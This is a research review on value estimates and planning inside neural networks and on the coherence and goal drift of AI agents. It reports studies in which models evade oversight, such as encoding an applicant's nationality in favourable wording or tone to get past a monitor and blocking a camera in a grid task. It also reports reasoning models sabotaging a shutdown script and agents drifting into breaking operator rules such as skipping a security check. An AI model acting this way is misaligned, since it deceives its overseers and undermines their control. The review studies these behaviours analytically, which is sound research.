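In the loan task, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and the sign of their cash flow 70% of the time, so using nationality earned a high reward. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model avoided the penalty by describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on an application, this model's accuracy dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality,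 and was unaffected by the change.

In the grid, each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so a second box makes up for as many as 100 extra steps. The agent learned to block the camera only when it was trained to count rewards far enough ahead to include the second box.

In the two language-model tasks, both kinds of training used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards reached earlier actions. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of looking ahead, but not the effect of the learned value function, because a method without a critic can carry later rewards back just as well.

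Farquhar and colleagues also replaced the overseer's approval in the loan task with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The loophole returned, and the model learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, which influenced the frozen model's decision. Labelling a step by the result of a sampled continuation gives a value estimate, which rewards any step that leads to a high score, including steps that no overseer would approve. Many process reward models learn from such labels, so rewarding a model step by step does not by itself keep its plans understandable to people.

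MONA cannot prevent loopholes that need only one step, such as writing a program that looks up the expected test results. It also misses good plans that the overseer would not recognize. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts at the time, and a system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not recommend the method for current systems, where they consider better monitoring sufficient.

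## Value estimates and plans found inside networks

A language model may already contain some of what an evaluator and a search procedure would add. Its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, might include an estimate of how well an attempt is going or a plan for what comes later. Researchers have found signs of both in several networks, including some built without a value function or search procedure. Showing that a network uses these estimates or plans is harder, because activations can contain information that never affects the output.

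### A value axis in a language model

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for an internal value estimate in Qwen3-8B, an open language model that outputs only token probabilities. They started from 300 guessing games. In each, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and gets +1 for each paragraph that satisfies it and −1 for each that doesn't. At some point the player works out the rule, and from then on satisfies it on the first try every time. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write the player's part so that they could choose when the player worked out the rule.

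They then ran the games through Qwen3-8B and recorded its activations on the first new paragraph after the discovery. Once the player has written the dash, success in that round is secure. The value axis is the average change at that point:

v = average over games of (mean activation after the dash − mean activation before it)

In games with other rules, the word or symbol that satisfies the rule replaces the dash. The result is a direction in activation space. A text gets a high value if its activations point in that direction.

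Jiang and colleagues tested the axis on games with 25 new rules. At two of the model's layers, its AUROC was above 0.95, meaning a randomly chosen token from after the rule was satisfied scored higher than one from before it more than 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the "after" tokens also come later in the paragraph in both the new and old games, so an axis that tracked position could do well on this test.

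Results on other tasks are better evidence. The researchers had Qwen3-8B attempt 455 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, ten times each. About 35% of the attempts included a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck", which the researchers counted as backtracking. These attempts had lower values on average, and the value dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. Steering the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations made it backtrack less often and say more often that its answer would be correct. Subtracting a multiple of v had the opposite effects. On programming problems, steering towards high value produced shorter solutions with fewer comments.

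The axis measures more than correctness. It scored working code above code with bugs, but it more clearly separated working code from the same code with its variable names replaced by single letters, a change that makes code harder to read but not wrong.

Preference training also changed the values. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model, each to pick one favourite word from a list. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and has no value function. The favourite had the highest value of the words on the list in 21% of trials before training, about the rate expected by chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The effect spread to unrelated work. When a copy had to use its favourite word in the names in a program, it wrote fewer comments, as it did when steered towards high value.

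### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, asked how many of a model's activations are needed to estimate value. They used temporal-difference learning to train a small network to predict, from the activations at one layer, whether the model would solve a problem. They then removed the inputs to which this network gave the least weight, and it predicted about as well with less than 1% of its inputs left. They call the remaining inputs value neurons, where a neuron is a single number in a layer's activations.

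They offer a theoretical reason to expect such information. For a policy that maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness,

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, V(s) is the value of the state and τ is the weight of the bonus. A good policy therefore reflects differences in value. But the policy stays the same if Q and V both rise by the same amount, so it only needs to reflect which actions are better than others. It could do this without any estimate of how well the attempt is going overall. Xu and colleagues present the argument as motivation rather than proof.

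To see whether the neurons matter, they set the top 1% in one early layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero.

| Test | Unchanged model | Value neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| Science questions (ARC) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| Recalling facts (PopQA) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| Recalling facts (EntityQuestions) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

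Setting the same number of random neurons to zero left accuracy on MATH500 at 77.0%. The value neurons therefore matter for reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show that they matter because they represent value. The researchers acknowledge that some of these neurons may have unusually large activations, and removing those could disrupt many computations. A long solution also gives a damaged model more chances to go wrong than a one-word answer does, which could explain why factual recall survived. The researchers describe their causal evidence as preliminary.

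The estimates are also only modestly predictive before the model starts writing. Averaged over four models and two sets of problems, the value neurons predicted success with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. At the end of an answer, the neurons' AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

Xu and colleagues also found dopamine neurons, which they named after the brain cells that signal when a reward is better or worse than expected. These neurons track the change in value from one paragraph to the next. In one example, a neuron's activation peaked when the model found the key step in a problem, and in another it dropped when the model made a logical error. The researchers didn't switch these neurons off directly, but setting value neurons in earlier layers to zero made the dopamine neurons in later layers much less informative.

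The researchers then used the dopamine neurons to guide an external search. The model wrote four candidates for each paragraph, and the program kept the one for which the neurons predicted the most progress. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program chose a candidate at random. An evaluator that reads the model's own activations can therefore serve as a process reward model, although the researchers still had to train the part that reads them.

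### Training with a model's own value estimates

POISE, a system introduced by Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, replaces the critic with a linear formula that predicts the average reward for a problem from the model's internal activations and a measure of its uncertainty about each token. GRPO estimates this average, called the baseline, from a group of answers, while PPO uses a critic that is often as large as the model. POISE updates its formula throughout training, which takes almost no compute.

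A baseline that needs few answers per problem leaves room for more problems. If a training step uses B answers in total, with m for each problem, the variance of the weight update is

(variation within problems + m × variation between problems) / B

Going from two answers per problem to eight quadruples the second part, which is large when a model trains on mathematics, code and tables together.

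The formula uses activations from a finished answer, so its prediction can partly reflect whether that answer is right. If it predicted 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one, the advantages would be only +0.1 and −0.1, and the model would learn little from either. Choi and colleagues avoid this by having the model write two answers to each problem and calculating the baseline for each from the activations of the other. This version scored 50.1% on a set of mathematics tests, compared with 40.7% for a version that wrote one answer and calculated the baseline from it.

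The table compares average scores on 17 sets of problems for two models. The second method is the closest comparison because it also generates two answers, but it uses each answer's actual reward as the baseline for the other.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 34.8% |
| Two answers, other answer's reward as baseline | 56.4% | 48.3% |
| Eight answers, group average (DAPO, a version of GRPO) | 56.8% | 48.0% |
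| Two answers, baseline from activations (POISE) | 58.1% | 49.9% |

POISE also did slightly better on the mathematics tests than PPO with a full-sized critic, which scored 49.3%. The model's activations therefore held enough information to replace the critic. But the estimate affects only how the weights change after an answer is finished, so POISE doesn't show that the model uses its own estimates while writing.

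### Confidence or desire?

A high internal value could mean that the model predicts that it will succeed at its current task, which is confidence, or that it favours an outcome and will choose it when it can, which is closer to desire. A person can be confident of finishing a dull form without wanting to fill it in. If the signals found so far are only forecasts of success, they don't by themselves give the model a goal.

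A footnote in the value-axis paper describes the most direct test of whether the axis represents how much the model wants something. Jiang and colleagues gave the model a list of words, asked it to pick the one that stood out, and steered the activations on one option towards high value. If the axis represented wanting, the model should have picked that option more often. But strong steering in either direction made the model pick it less often than the roughly 38% of the time it did without steering.

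The preference training results fit the same reading. Training raised the rate at which the copies picked their favourite word from 27% to 88%, but the favourite had the highest value in only 36.2% of trials, so the copies must often have picked it when another word scored higher on the axis. The favourite's value also rose in the model's own answers but hardly changed when the word appeared in the user's list. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis tracks the model's confidence in what it is doing, and most of their other results support this. For example, after further training on a benchmark, the values of correct answers to new questions of the same kind rose, while those of correct answers on a different benchmark did not.

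Jiang and colleagues used the same games to find a second direction, the boundary axis, which behaves more like a preference. It is the difference between the activations on a paragraph written after the first +1 and those on the successful paragraph just before it. When they steered an option in the user's list along this axis, the model picked it 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. They suggest that the axis represents how good something is, in the sense of being likely to earn approval. The effect is small and they tested it on only ten words, but the value axis is not the only direction worth examining for something like desire.

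Confidence can also help a system pursue a goal. A low value estimate makes Qwen3-8B drop an approach and try another, which is control in Demski's sense. But this signal only affects when the model changes direction. Which direction it takes depends on the goal, which comes from elsewhere, usually the prompt.

### Finding a plan in a Sokoban network

The best evidence of internal planning comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues at DeepMind designed a network for such games that runs the same layers several times before each move. It has policy and value outputs and learns by actor-critic training, with no programmed search or simulator of the game. Yet it solves more levels when given extra time before its first move, which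 led the team to suggest that it plans.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this suggestion by looking inside such a network. Their first tool was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. The network keeps 32 numbers for each square of the maze at each layer. For every square, the probe calculates a score for each of five answers to the question of where the next box to leave that square will go: up, down, left, right or nowhere. The score for answer k is

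l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers and w_k is a list of weights that the probe learns from recorded games. The answers for all the squares together usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, before the network has made the moves. Probes that read the maze itself did much worse, so the information came from the network's own processing.

A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and the network normally took the short one. They added the probe's "nowhere" weights to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one:

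new g = g + w_k

With edits at the last layer, the network took the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% when the researchers added random weights of the same size. In another 200 levels, where a box could take either route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made similar edits on standard hard levels. Their experiments show why probing isn't enough to establish that a network acts on a plan. One probe predicted the directions in which boxes would move, and could predict more than 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. Editing the activations it read changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. Another probe predicted the player's own movements fairly well, but editing those activations worked in only 7.1% of cases. The plan the network acts on is therefore mostly about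 boxes.

Both groups found that plans improved when the network had more time to think. When the researchers made it wait at the start of a level, the decoded routes became longer and matched its later moves more closely. Taufeeque and colleagues report that six extra thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, mostly because the network avoided pushing a box too early. They also found that the network sometimes walked in circles before touching a box, although every step loses it 0.1 points. It had apparently learned in training to do this to get more time to plan, since its plans improved faster than usual while it circled, and giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circling.

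### How the network builds its plan

A plan can form without a search. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, predicting how well each would turn out and choosing the best. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the Sokoban network does not do this. They could not find a value for each plan in its activations. The levels on which it needed more thinking time also did not match those on which A*, a standard search algorithm, examined more positions.

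A year later, an overlapping team reached a different conclusion about the same network. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read plans without a probe. The network's activations form 96 grids the size of the maze, and 59 of them mark where a box or the player will move in a given direction. Erasing what these 59 grids carried over from earlier steps cut the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The weights connecting the grids show how the network builds a route:

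1. **Start.** It marks squares next to boxes and targets.
2. **Extend.** It lengthens each route by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. It prefers to go straight and turns mainly when it has to.
3. **Prune.** An obstacle produces a negative activation, which spreads back along the route and erases it, so that another route can take over.
4. **Choose.** When two routes lead a box in different directions from the same square, the direction with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

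The researchers checked the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but when they cut the connections between the grids for "down" and "right", both routes stayed active. They also used their account to extend the network's abilities. It had trained only on 10-by-10 mazes, but it solved a 40-by-40 maze after they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4.

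Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment. They regard the activations in these grids as a learned value function, because positive activation spreads from targets, negative activation spreads from obstacles, and the network compares the two to choose a route. This value function differs from the training reward, which penalizes every step, because the activations do not weaken on longer routes. The network usually takes the shorter route because it finishes connecting that one first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

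The claim is partly convincing. The network generates alternatives, drops those that fail and chooses among the rest, which is what Hubinger and colleagues mean by search. It is less clear that the network represents an objective explicitly, because the activation that marks a route also serves as the route's score. There is therefore no separate objective that engineers could replace, as they can replace the evaluator in an external search. This largely explains why the 2024 and 2025 papers disagree. The network doesn't attach a number to each complete plan, so researchers will find search in it only if they accept competition between partly built routes as a simple form of search.

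### Look-ahead in chess and gradient steps in transformers

The network can copy Sokoban's layout square by square, which makes its plans unusually easy to find. In 2024, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for similar plans in the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program built on AlphaZero's method. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), they found that the network represented the best moves up to three ply ahead (a ply is one move by one player) without help from the program's tree search.

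Look-ahead is only part of planning. A network that represents its own next move, the opponent's reply and its move after that has followed one line of play, but it may not have compared that line with others. Bush and colleagues note that the chess study did not investigate planning more generally. Leela's network also learned from the results of tree searches, so its look-ahead is consistent with the idea that a network can learn some search by copying it. This result can't show whether a network would learn to look ahead without a search to copy.

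A very different kind of internal optimization appears in transformers trained only to predict. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues argued that such networks can fit a small model to the examples in their input. The basic idea needs only a little algebra. Suppose the input contains pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the task is to predict y for a new number x. One method is to assume y = wx, start with w = 0 and take one step of gradient descent, which changes w in the direction that reduces the squared error:

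w = η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

where η is the size of the step. The prediction is then

wx = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ x)

A transformer's attention layers can calculate a sum of this form. In its simplest version, attention compares the current item with each earlier one and uses the results as weights when adding up the earlier items' contents. Here, it multiplies x by each xᵢ and uses the products to weight the yᵢ. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new x of 3 and η = 0.2, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, the correct answer. A transformer with several layers can take several steps.

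The network's weights stay fixed while it does this, and only w, which exists only in the activations, changes. The network is optimizing an objective of its own, the error on the examples in its input, so it arguably counts as a mesa-optimizer. But the objective concerns numbers the network has already seen, and the network takes no action to change anything. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore do not count this as agentic behaviour. It is good evidence that a network can learn to optimize from training on prediction alone, but weak evidence that it learns to pursue goals in the world that way.

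### Planning ahead in language models

Language models can plan openly by writing a plan down, so the studies described here look for plans that stay in the activations. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). They argue that predicting a later word from the activations does not demonstrate a plan, because a program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 also has predictable future output but plans nothing.

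In their simplest test, Hanna and Ameisen asked five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer here is "an accountant", and a model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" rather than "a". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

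The researchers then broke the models' activations down into features, each of which should represent one concept. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote "an". Turning such features off where a model had succeeded made it less likely to write "an". Making them five times stronger where a model had failed made it much more likely to write "an". The second result also held for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which apparently had the beginnings of the same mechanism. These models choose a word to fit a later one they have planned, but they plan only a word or two ahead.

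Rhyming couplets need a longer plan, because the whole second line should lead naturally to the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned this way, as Hanna and Ameisen recount. Given a first line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active in the model before it wrote the second line. Changing the feature changed both the final word and the words before it.

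Hanna and Ameisen found much less evidence of planning in Qwen3. When they replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-parameter model used the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets. Without intervention, it rhymed correctly in only about 60%. So the model had stored the rhyme and later used it. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach, so the model showed little sign of planning backwards from the rhyme.

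*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared three families of models on the same task. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, a method called activation patching. In Gemma-3-27B, a single replacement changed the rhyme in up to 63% of cases. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. When generating the rhyming word, these two models used the last word of the first line, although the same information was available at the line break.

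Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Rhyme information that passed through these heads was enough to change the rhyme in 57% of cases. This shows that the model carries the rhyme forward and uses it, but not that it had already chosen a final word or compared several.

How far ahead a model prepares seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's processing of a prompt has in common with its later states. This overlap faded after a few tokens on texts that followed artificial grammars, but lasted much longer when the model had to find a path through a graph.

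The open models in these tests are small by current standards, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with size. They also suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because it supplies the correct next word even after the model predicts a wrong one. So far, the evidence for language models shows short plans and stored constraints, but not the competition between alternatives found in the Sokoban network.

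### Are the added parts necessary?

The networks differ in whether they had a value output and whether they learned from a search.

| Network | Value output of its own? | Learned from search results? | What researchers found inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Yes | No | Plans that determine its moves, and competition between routes |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | Yes | The best moves up to three ply ahead |
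| Transformers that fit examples | No | No | Steps similar to gradient descent |
| Qwen3-8B | No | Not reported | A value estimate that affects backtracking |
| Gemma-3-27B | No | Not reported | A stored rhyme that determines a later word |

The Sokoban network learned to build and choose plans without any programmed search, either in training or in play, so internal planning doesn't require external search. Developers therefore can't rule out internal planning just because they never attached a search to a network.

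Qwen3-8B has no value output, yet its activations contain a value estimate that affects what it does. It is less clear where this estimate comes from. Jiang and colleagues did not study whether it arose when the model learned to predict text or in later training, but they note that Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) found a similar axis that reinforcement learning uses. Xu and colleagues found value neurons in overlapping positions in two models that came from the same base model but went through different reinforcement learning, which suggests that at least some of the structure existed before that training.

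Nobody has shown whether planning like the Sokoban network's can develop without a value function. That network learned with a critic throughout, and neither group trained a copy without one. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers to explore trees without a critic, but those transformers searched by moving through the trees rather than by comparing plans before acting.

None of these studies found a language model that uses its own value estimate to choose between plans. The estimates and the plans appeared in separate experiments, and the value axis clearly affected only whether the model continued or changed course. In Xu and colleagues' search experiment, the models' activations carried information about which paragraph was best, but the models did not make full use of it when sampling on their own. Accuracy rose when an outside program used that information to choose the paragraph.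 An external rule that acts on a model's internal value estimate can therefore make the whole system better at reaching its goal.

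## Whether behaviour becomes more coherent

A system can be good at a task without being coherent. It might pursue a different goal each time it runs, or lose track of its goal partway through a long task. Value-guided search could plausibly help with both problems, because the same evaluator scores every candidate. But no published experiment appears to have measured coherence or goal pursuit in the same language model with and without such a search. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from models with no added evaluator.

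### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They gave models the same tasks many times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the individual results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

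error-incoherence = total variance / total error

An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes follow no pattern. Suppose a coding agent's work passes a test in 70% of runs, with a pass counting as 1 and a failure as 0. The average is 0.7, which is 0.3 short of perfect, so bias² is 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The total error is 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30, and the error-incoherence is 0.21/0.30 = 0.7.

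The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, faults in real software, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on log-probabilities.

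Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took, in every setting. Harder questions take more reasoning, so to separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much more incoherent, so the difficulty of the question can't explain the difference. Long reasoning still may not cause incoherence, since a model that is already confused may write more. An online reply, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, also argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion.

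Unlike letting a model ramble, giving it a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more chances to backtrack and correct themselves.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models also became more incoherent with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions, while Llama 3 models did not. The paper also includes a small survey in which one group ranked 60 AI models, organisms, humans and institutions by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

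### Transformers that imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict an optimizer's next step. The optimizer searched for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables by repeatedly moving a fixed distance downhill. After training, each transformer took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

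Larger transformers had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster with size. The researchers conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. This goes further than the result supports, because the small models' bias may show only that they could not do the task, not that they had the wrong objective. The transformers also always chose their most probable output, so the variance reflects differences between starting points, not between repeated attempts. They learned to copy steps, which can be done without comparing alternatives as a mesa-optimizer does.

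The paper gives a more general reason to expect incoherence. A language model generates one state after another, and very few systems that do this optimize a fixed objective, so developers have to work hard to produce one that does. Critics answered that very few such systems write grammatical English either, and training achieves that. One of the researchers replied that the critics' example supported the argument, because every useful property takes work. External search weakens the argument in any case, since engineers write the optimizer themselves instead of relying on training to produce it.

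### What error-incoherence leaves out

Critics objected that error-incoherence measures variance's share of the error but not how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of 0.999 but almost never fails, though its rare failures might still be serious. The researchers replied that they wanted to know what errors look like, regardless of how many there are. They also considered inconsistent failures safer, because a model that fails inconsistently would not keep an unwanted goal from one run to the next.

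Hägele and colleagues did accept part of the criticism of *The Hot Mess of AI*. As *From drift to hot mess failures variance in long horizon* notes, "coherence" has several meanings, and the paper studied only one. The conference abstract uses "incoherence", while a later version uses "error-incoherence". In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the effect of model size inconsistent and describe the results as "a piece of evidence" that future failures may resemble industrial accidents.

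Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more basic problem. They invented four sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original paper's code.

| How the nine answers divide | Score for error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 1.000 |
| Four correct, three for one wrong option and two for the other | 0.997 |
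| Three for each option | 0.940 |
| One correct, eight for the same wrong option | 0.125 |

Over a whole set of questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. When the most common answer is correct, the formula counts all of the error as variance. A model that answers a question correctly eight times out of nine therefore gets the worst possible score, slightly worse than a model that answers at random.

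This ratio can rise simply because a model improves. Suppose a small model answers ten questions nine times each. It gives the same wrong answer every time to five of them and makes one slip on each of the other five, so 5 of its 50 errors are slips and its score is 0.1. A larger model makes one slip on each of three questions and no other errors. Its score is 3/3 = 1, although it makes fewer slips and far fewer errors overall. The version for coding tasks also tends to rise as a model improves. In the earlier example, the error-incoherence of 0.7 equals the pass rate, and it would rise to 0.9 if the agent passed the test 90% of the time.

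Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures of incoherence to the original data, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three families. The claim that larger models are less coherent on hard questions therefore depends heavily on which measure is used.

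The finding about long reasoning is more secure because long and short attempts at the same question were about equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain the difference between them. The researchers also measured how much open-ended answers to safety questions varied in meaning, which doesn't require a correct answer. This variation generally increased with longer reasoning too.

Another objection is that the measure combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look up something it needed to know, or give the wrong weight to two conflicting values. Repeating the instruction just before the decision might fix the first failure but not the third. An agent can also vary its behaviour deliberately, and so look incoherent while competently pursuing a goal. Good rock-paper-scissors players vary their moves, and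 a model trying to give wrong answers could choose a different one each time.

### Contradictions between answers

A coherent model may also give different answers because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference. Graham and colleagues describe reasoning models that sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work, which looked like self-preservation. Most of the resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task.

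To reduce such cases, they wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. The spread of answers is the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. A model that always takes the same position scores 0, and one that divides its answers equally between two positions scores 0.69.

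Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, so they rarely contradicted themselves. Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, and they don't claim that it proves these models coherent. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to write insecure code scored 0.89 and gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was.

Other researchers have used models like this one to study what a misaligned AI might do. A high rate of bad answers could come from a stable bad goal or from a mixture of incompatible roles, and for several of these models the mixture explains the answers better. Training a model hard on a narrow behaviour evidently doesn't always give it a consistent goal. But these models learned from example answers, so the results don't show what training with rewards or value estimates would do.

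### How selection makes errors consistent

A hypothetical example shows how an evaluator could make a model's occasional error its usual answer. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer X 10% of the time and the correct answer otherwise, and the evaluator always prefers X. Best-of-16 returns X if any of the sixteen samples is X, which has probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 81%.

The table shows how the error-incoherence changes, using the squared-error version of the formula.

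| How the program chooses | Chance of X | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 10% | 0.90 |
| Best of 16, evaluator prefers X | 81% | 0.19 |
| Best of 64, evaluator prefers X | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| Best of 16, evaluator prefers the correct answer | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |

Search with the bad evaluator turns the model's occasional mistake into the system's usual answer, which makes the errors far more coherent by this measure. Search with the good evaluator makes the system nearly perfect but raises its error-incoherence to almost 1, because the few remaining errors are random. A study that reported only error-incoherence would therefore rank the system with the bad evaluator higher, which is the wrong order for most purposes.

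Answers can also be combined without an evaluator. Hägele and colleagues took groups of up to 32 attempts by o4-mini at the same science question and averaged the probabilities it gave to each option. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed about the same, so error-incoherence fell. In the invented example, a majority vote among sixteen samples would almost never choose X. Averaging preserves a model's usual tendency, while selection can replace that tendency with the evaluator's. The researchers add that averaging is often impractical for agents, which usually can't reset the world and try again.

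The original experiments had little chance of detecting this effect. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believed their tasks involved little of the second kind of bias, which includes an evaluator's preference for X. They worry that this kind would come to dominate the errors of capable models with poorly specified objectives. Their expectation that failures will resemble accidents therefore applies least to a system whose search exploits a flawed evaluator.

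### Goal drift in long runs

Consistency between attempts is different from keeping to a goal during one long attempt. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied it in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), using a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then used emails and news articles to press it towards the other goal, without ordering it to switch. A drift score of 0 meant that the agent invested as it did without this pressure, and 1 meant maximum drift.

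When the instructions plainly stated that the goal was profit, four models from 2024 had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them that profit was their only goal greatly reduced the drift. Drift was harder to prevent when the agent had to pursue another goal temporarily and then return to its main one. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this reliably, and even it often failed to sell its old investments after the longest temporary phase, which lasted about 90,000 tokens.

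Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by changing what the agents could read. When they replaced the earlier conversation with a single repeated token, most agents drifted much less, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. When they erased the history but kept the investments, drift no longer grew with the length of the temporary phase. The agents had apparently been continuing the pattern of their own earlier actions, as one would expect of a text predictor. The researchers consider part of this evidence only suggestive.

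Newer models are better at resisting pressure to drift from their goals. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They then had each model take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted in all the trading experiments.

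Some of the other models identified the right goal but only put new money into the right stocks and kept the wrong ones they already held. This resembles the failure to use existing abilities that Everitt and colleagues measure. Unclear instructions explained some of the drift. GPT-5-mini kept to its goal consistently once the instructions specified that the whole budget, including existing investments, had to be used for that goal.

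Drift can also have a consistent direction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve requests in a row, along with a rule that favoured one value over another. The code included comments with arguments for breaking the rule. When the rule required skipping a security check for speed, GPT-5 mini broke it increasingly often, and in every run by the ninth request. It rarely broke the opposite rule, which required the check. Claude Haiku 4.5 similarly drifted towards privacy, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from it.

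Drift that goes in the same direction in every run is a bias, and averaging several runs wouldn't remove it. It may even come from values that training successfully instilled but that conflict with the operator's instructions. An agent can therefore become less faithful to its assigned goal while its behaviour remains quite easy to predict from another goal.

Value-guided search could counteract drift if the evaluator compared each proposed action with the original instructions without seeing the messages that had influenced the model. Koh and colleagues' web agent has part of this design, since its evaluator always receives the user's instruction. But an evaluator that reads the whole history might drift along with the model, and the search can't choose an action that follows the instructions if the model never proposes one.

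### Other code around the model

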